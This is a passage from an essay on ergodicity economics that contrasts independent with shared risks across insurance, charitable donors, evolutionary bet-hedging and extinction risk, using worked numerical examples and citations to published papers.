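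Peters and Adamou (2022), in *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle*, offer this as a reason cooperation is so common in nature. Their model leaves out the cost of running the pool. It also assumes at first that nobody leaves, although a player who has just won $50 could keep it by walking away. Peters and Adamou answer that the others can exclude a deserter, who then falls further and further behind.

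All of this depends on separate coins. If one coin decides the result for everyone, all the players hold $150 or all hold $60, and sharing changes nothing. Let ρ be the correlation between players' results, which is 0 for separate coins and 1 for a common coin. In Peters and Adamou's model, where wealth fluctuates continuously, N players who pool grow at the rate

μ − (σ²/2) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N,

where μ is the growth rate of the average and σ measures the size of one player's swings. As N increases, the rate approaches μ − ρσ²/2, which is also the rate for 1/ρ fully independent players. With a correlation of 0.1, a billion people who share everything do no better than ten independent ones.

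### Insurers and donors

Insurance works in much the same way. *Insurance makes wealth grow faster* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) considers a merchant worth $100,000 who sends out a ship. A safe voyage earns $4,000, but there is a 5% chance of losing the ship, which costs $30,000 to replace. An insurer offers to cover the ship and the lost profit, $34,000 in all, for a fee of $1,800. The expected claim is $1,700, so on average the insurer gains $100 from the contract and the merchant loses $100, which means a risk-neutral merchant would refuse it.

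The contract nevertheless raises the merchant's growth rate from 1.9% to 2.2% a voyage. An insurer worth $1 million also gains, by about 0.007% a voyage. Economists can get the same figures by assuming that both parties have log utility.

An insurer worth $100,000 would lower its growth rate by selling this contract, and it would need about $300,000 for the sale to be worthwhile. For a very rich insurer, the gain in growth rate is almost exactly the expected profit divided by its wealth. Such a company can maximize expected profit, which is why economists can often treat insurers as risk neutral. Peters and Adamou add that a company that ignored its own size would accept contracts larger than its wealth and eventually go bankrupt.

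The losses also have to be independent. Suppose the $1 million insurer covers 100 of these ships, for an expected profit of $10,000. If the ships sink separately, it pays for about five of them, and 35 losses would bankrupt it. If they all sail through the same storm, with a 5% chance that every ship sinks, the expected profit is still $10,000, but the insurer has a 5% chance of owing $3.4 million.

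A donor's position is similar. Suppose a cause has $1 billion, and one donor controls $1 million of it. Even if the good the cause does rises only with the logarithm of its funds, this donor can stake the whole million on double or nothing at any chance of winning above about 50.025%, because losing would cost the cause only a thousandth of its money. A donor who supplies half the money would need much better odds to stake all of it.

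A thousand donors with $1 million each could all reason this way, and if their bets are separate, the cause will do well. But if they all buy the same cryptocurrency, all its funding depends on one bet, even though no donor's choice looks rash on its own. Before acting as if they were risk neutral, donors therefore need to know what the others are betting on as well as how small their own share is.

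Humanity as a whole is like an insurer whose ships are all in the same storm. When a firm fails, its workers and customers can go elsewhere, and when a flood destroys a city, the rest of the country can help rebuild it, but after human extinction nobody would be left to help.

### Seeds and shared weather

Biologists study the same difference in populations. Collins (2024), in *The psychological and genes’ eye view of ergodicity economics*, restates the coin flip as a bet on offspring. One type of animal always has one offspring, while the other averages 1.5 if its coin lands heads and 0.6 if it lands tails.

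If each animal flips its own coin, the gambling type grows by about 5% a generation and soon outnumbers the cautious type. The gamblers don't need to pool anything, because about half of a large population wins in every generation. If a single coin flip decides the outcome for all the gamblers in each generation, their numbers shrink by an average of about 5% a generation in the long run, and they eventually die out.

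Starting numbers also matter. In Collins's simulations where each animal flipped its own coin, a single gambling mutant failed to establish itself about 70% of the time, because early losses could end its line before there were enough members for good and bad flips to average out. Collins uses the model to argue, against Peters, that an animal that maximizes its own long-run growth rate loses out when risks are independent, even though reproduction is multiplicative.

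Natural selection therefore favors the lineage with the highest ordinary average number of offspring when risks are independent, and the one with the highest *geometric mean* of its growth factors over the generations when risks are shared. This second measure is called geometric-mean fitness. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so for the coin it is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95.

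Drought is a shared risk for desert plants. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. A seed that sprouts produces four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a dormant seed always survives to the next year. If a fraction g of the seeds sprouts, the number of seeds is multiplied by 1 + 3g in a wet year and by 1 − g in a dry one.

This is a Kelly bet at odds of three to one, so the best share of seeds to sprout is 0.5 − 0.5/3, or one third. A lineage that sprouts this share grows by about 15% a year in the long run. Sprouting every seed would double the lineage each year on average, but the first drought would kill it. Biologists call the cautious strategy *bet-hedging*, because the plant gives up some average reproduction for steadier results. If rain fell on each seed independently, holding seeds back would only slow the lineage's growth.

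In *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019) tested a more realistic version, which also allows for competition between plants, on ten species with 30 years of records. Its predictions explained 69% of the variation between species in the share of seeds that sprout. Species whose dormant seeds survive better keep more of them dormant, as the theory implies. Most species keep more seeds dormant than the model predicts.

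The geometric mean of a population's growth doesn't fully determine its chance of survival. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated shrinking populations that all had the same geometric mean. After 100 generations, more of the populations with highly variable growth had survived. For a population that is dying out anyway, variability gives some chance of a lucky run, as bold play does for a gambler at bad odds.

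### Robson's argument

The economist Arthur Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, concludes that in a world with both kinds of risk, selection favours individuals who are less averse to independent risk than to risk they share with everyone else. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives the rule, which is to average the number of offspring within each possible environment, such as a wet or a dry year, and then take the expected logarithm of these averages across the environments.

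This can favour a gamble with worse odds. Suppose an animal has two offspring after a good harvest and an average of half an offspring after a bad one. If all the animals depend on the same harvest, which has a 50% chance of being good, the population neither grows nor shrinks in the long run. If each animal has its own independent harvest with a 49% chance of being good, the population grows by about 23% a generation. A utility function that depends only on the animal's own offspring can't explain a preference for the 49% chance.

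Selection can also favour a strategy that leaves most of a lineage exposed to a rare disaster. Robson describes squirrels that either gather enough nuts for a long winter, with a one-half chance of surviving the autumn, or gather fewer, with a three-quarters chance. If one winter in 100 is long, a lineage that never prepares for it will eventually die out. But the fittest lineage prepares only 3% of its members, so a long winter leaves 1.5% of the lineage alive. The lineage can withstand losing nearly all its members once a century on average because the survivors can multiply again.

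The economist Robin Hanson (1997) suggests in *Evolved Preferences* that Robson's result may explain why people seem less concerned about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse. Even if this explains where the fear came from, it doesn't show that people ought to act on it, since natural selection also produced a taste for sugar that people do not always do well to follow.

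### One person in ten, or a one in ten chance for everyone

Suppose each of eight billion people has a separate 10% chance of dying in some period. Almost exactly 7.2 billion will survive. If instead there is a 10% chance that everyone dies together, the expected number of survivors is also 7.2 billion, but the actual number will be either eight billion or zero.

The planner in Jones's model treats these risks as equivalent because each individual has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people think the risks shouldn't count the same, and that a planner who agreed might accept a lower extinction risk.

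There is a serious argument for treating separate and shared risks alike. If people cared only about their own survival and had to choose between a separate 10% risk of death for each person and a 9.9% risk that everyone dies together, all of them would choose the shared risk. A planner who imposed the separate risk would overrule everyone and cause eight million more deaths on average. The separate risk would also leave billions of people in mourning, which extinction would not.

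But people care about more than their own survival, and future generations are affected too. A population that loses a tenth of its members can recover and learn from the disaster. Jones's planner does count later generations, but in his model the population grows at a rate that doesn't depend on its size. Losing a tenth of the people therefore means a tenth fewer people at every later date, and the two risks remain equivalent.

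Suppose instead that the Earth has room for eight billion people and that births replace any losses within each period. After 100 periods with separate 10% risks, there are still eight billion people. With a shared 10% risk, the chance that anyone is left is about 1 in 38,000, and the expected population is about 210,000. A risk-neutral planner should strongly prefer the separate risks, even with no extra weight on avoiding extinction.

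A planner who values each additional person less than the last would object to the shared risk even in a single period. If value rises with the square root of the population, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as losing 19% of the people for certain. The diminishing returns in Jones's model make no difference here, because they apply only to consumption.

The argument from individual prospects works if later generations don't matter, or if the population never recovers from its losses. Recovery seems more realistic when one person in ten has died, so I expect most planners who count future people to treat shared death as far worse.

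### Other Earths

In Cowen's double-or-nothing game, every Earth depends on the same coin flip, so a player who never stops is certain to lose everything. The game is very different if each Earth flips its own coin. Each Earth then has a 51% chance of becoming two and a 49% chance of disappearing, and every new Earth flips for itself.

Let q be the chance that everything descended from one Earth eventually disappears. Either the first flip loses, or it wins and both new lines later die out:

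q = 0.49 + 0.51q².

The chance of eventually dying out is 0.49/0.51, or about 96%, which leaves a 4% chance of lasting for ever. Starting with 100 Earths raises the chance of lasting for ever to about 98%. The expected number of Earths grows by 2% a round in both versions, so expected value alone doesn't distinguish them.

Separate settlements would give humanity something like separate coins, provided that disasters stayed local. Suppose a settlement has a 10% chance of dying out each century:

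| Arrangement | Chance that anyone is left after ten centuries |
|---|---|
| One settlement | 35% |
| Two settlements that never help each other | 58% |
| Two settlements, where a survivor refounds the other each century | 90% |
| The same, with an added 1% risk per century to both at once | 82% |

Refounding dead settlements helps a civilization survive, much as sharing after every flip helps bettors' wealth grow. Okabe and colleagues likewise find that a population survives much better if its members spread to places with different histories. But the added 1% risk would limit the chance of survival to about 90%, even with an unlimited number of settlements.

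Civilizations elsewhere in the universe that never met us couldn't refound ours, but they would still matter to someone who adds up well-being wherever it occurs. Suppose a thousand civilizations each play Cowen's game with their own coin. After ten rounds, about 1.2 civilizations remain on average, with 1,024 Earths each, and there is a 30% chance that none remain. After twenty rounds, the chance that any remain is about 0.14%. So even with a thousand bettors, the average is meaningful for only a few rounds.

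The existence of other civilizations would also matter to someone who values the total logarithmically. If humanity is one of a thousand equally good civilizations, this person should risk it whenever the chance of winning is above about 50.025%, like the donor with a thousandth of the money. If humanity is alone, they should refuse unless winning is certain. Whether to gamble with the Earth would then depend on what astronomers find. This is hard to believe, and the objection resembles Cowen's complaint about putting a ceiling on total value.

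Parallel universes raise the same issue. Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, write that for a single system the expected value is an average over "imagined parallel universes". Some physicists think such universes are real and that every possible result of a quantum event happens in one of them. If so, someone who cares equally about all of them could regard a 51% quantum coin as a nearly certain gain of 2%. That gain would not help the inhabitants of a losing universe. The winners could never rescue them if the universes were separate, as Bankman-Fried asked for in the Conversations with Tyler interview.

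Real gambles with technology also differ from quantum coins because much of the risk comes from ignorance. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a safety method has a basic flaw. If the flaw is in the mathematics, it exists in every universe where people use that method. More universes don't average this risk out, because there is still a 10% chance that the method fails in all of them.
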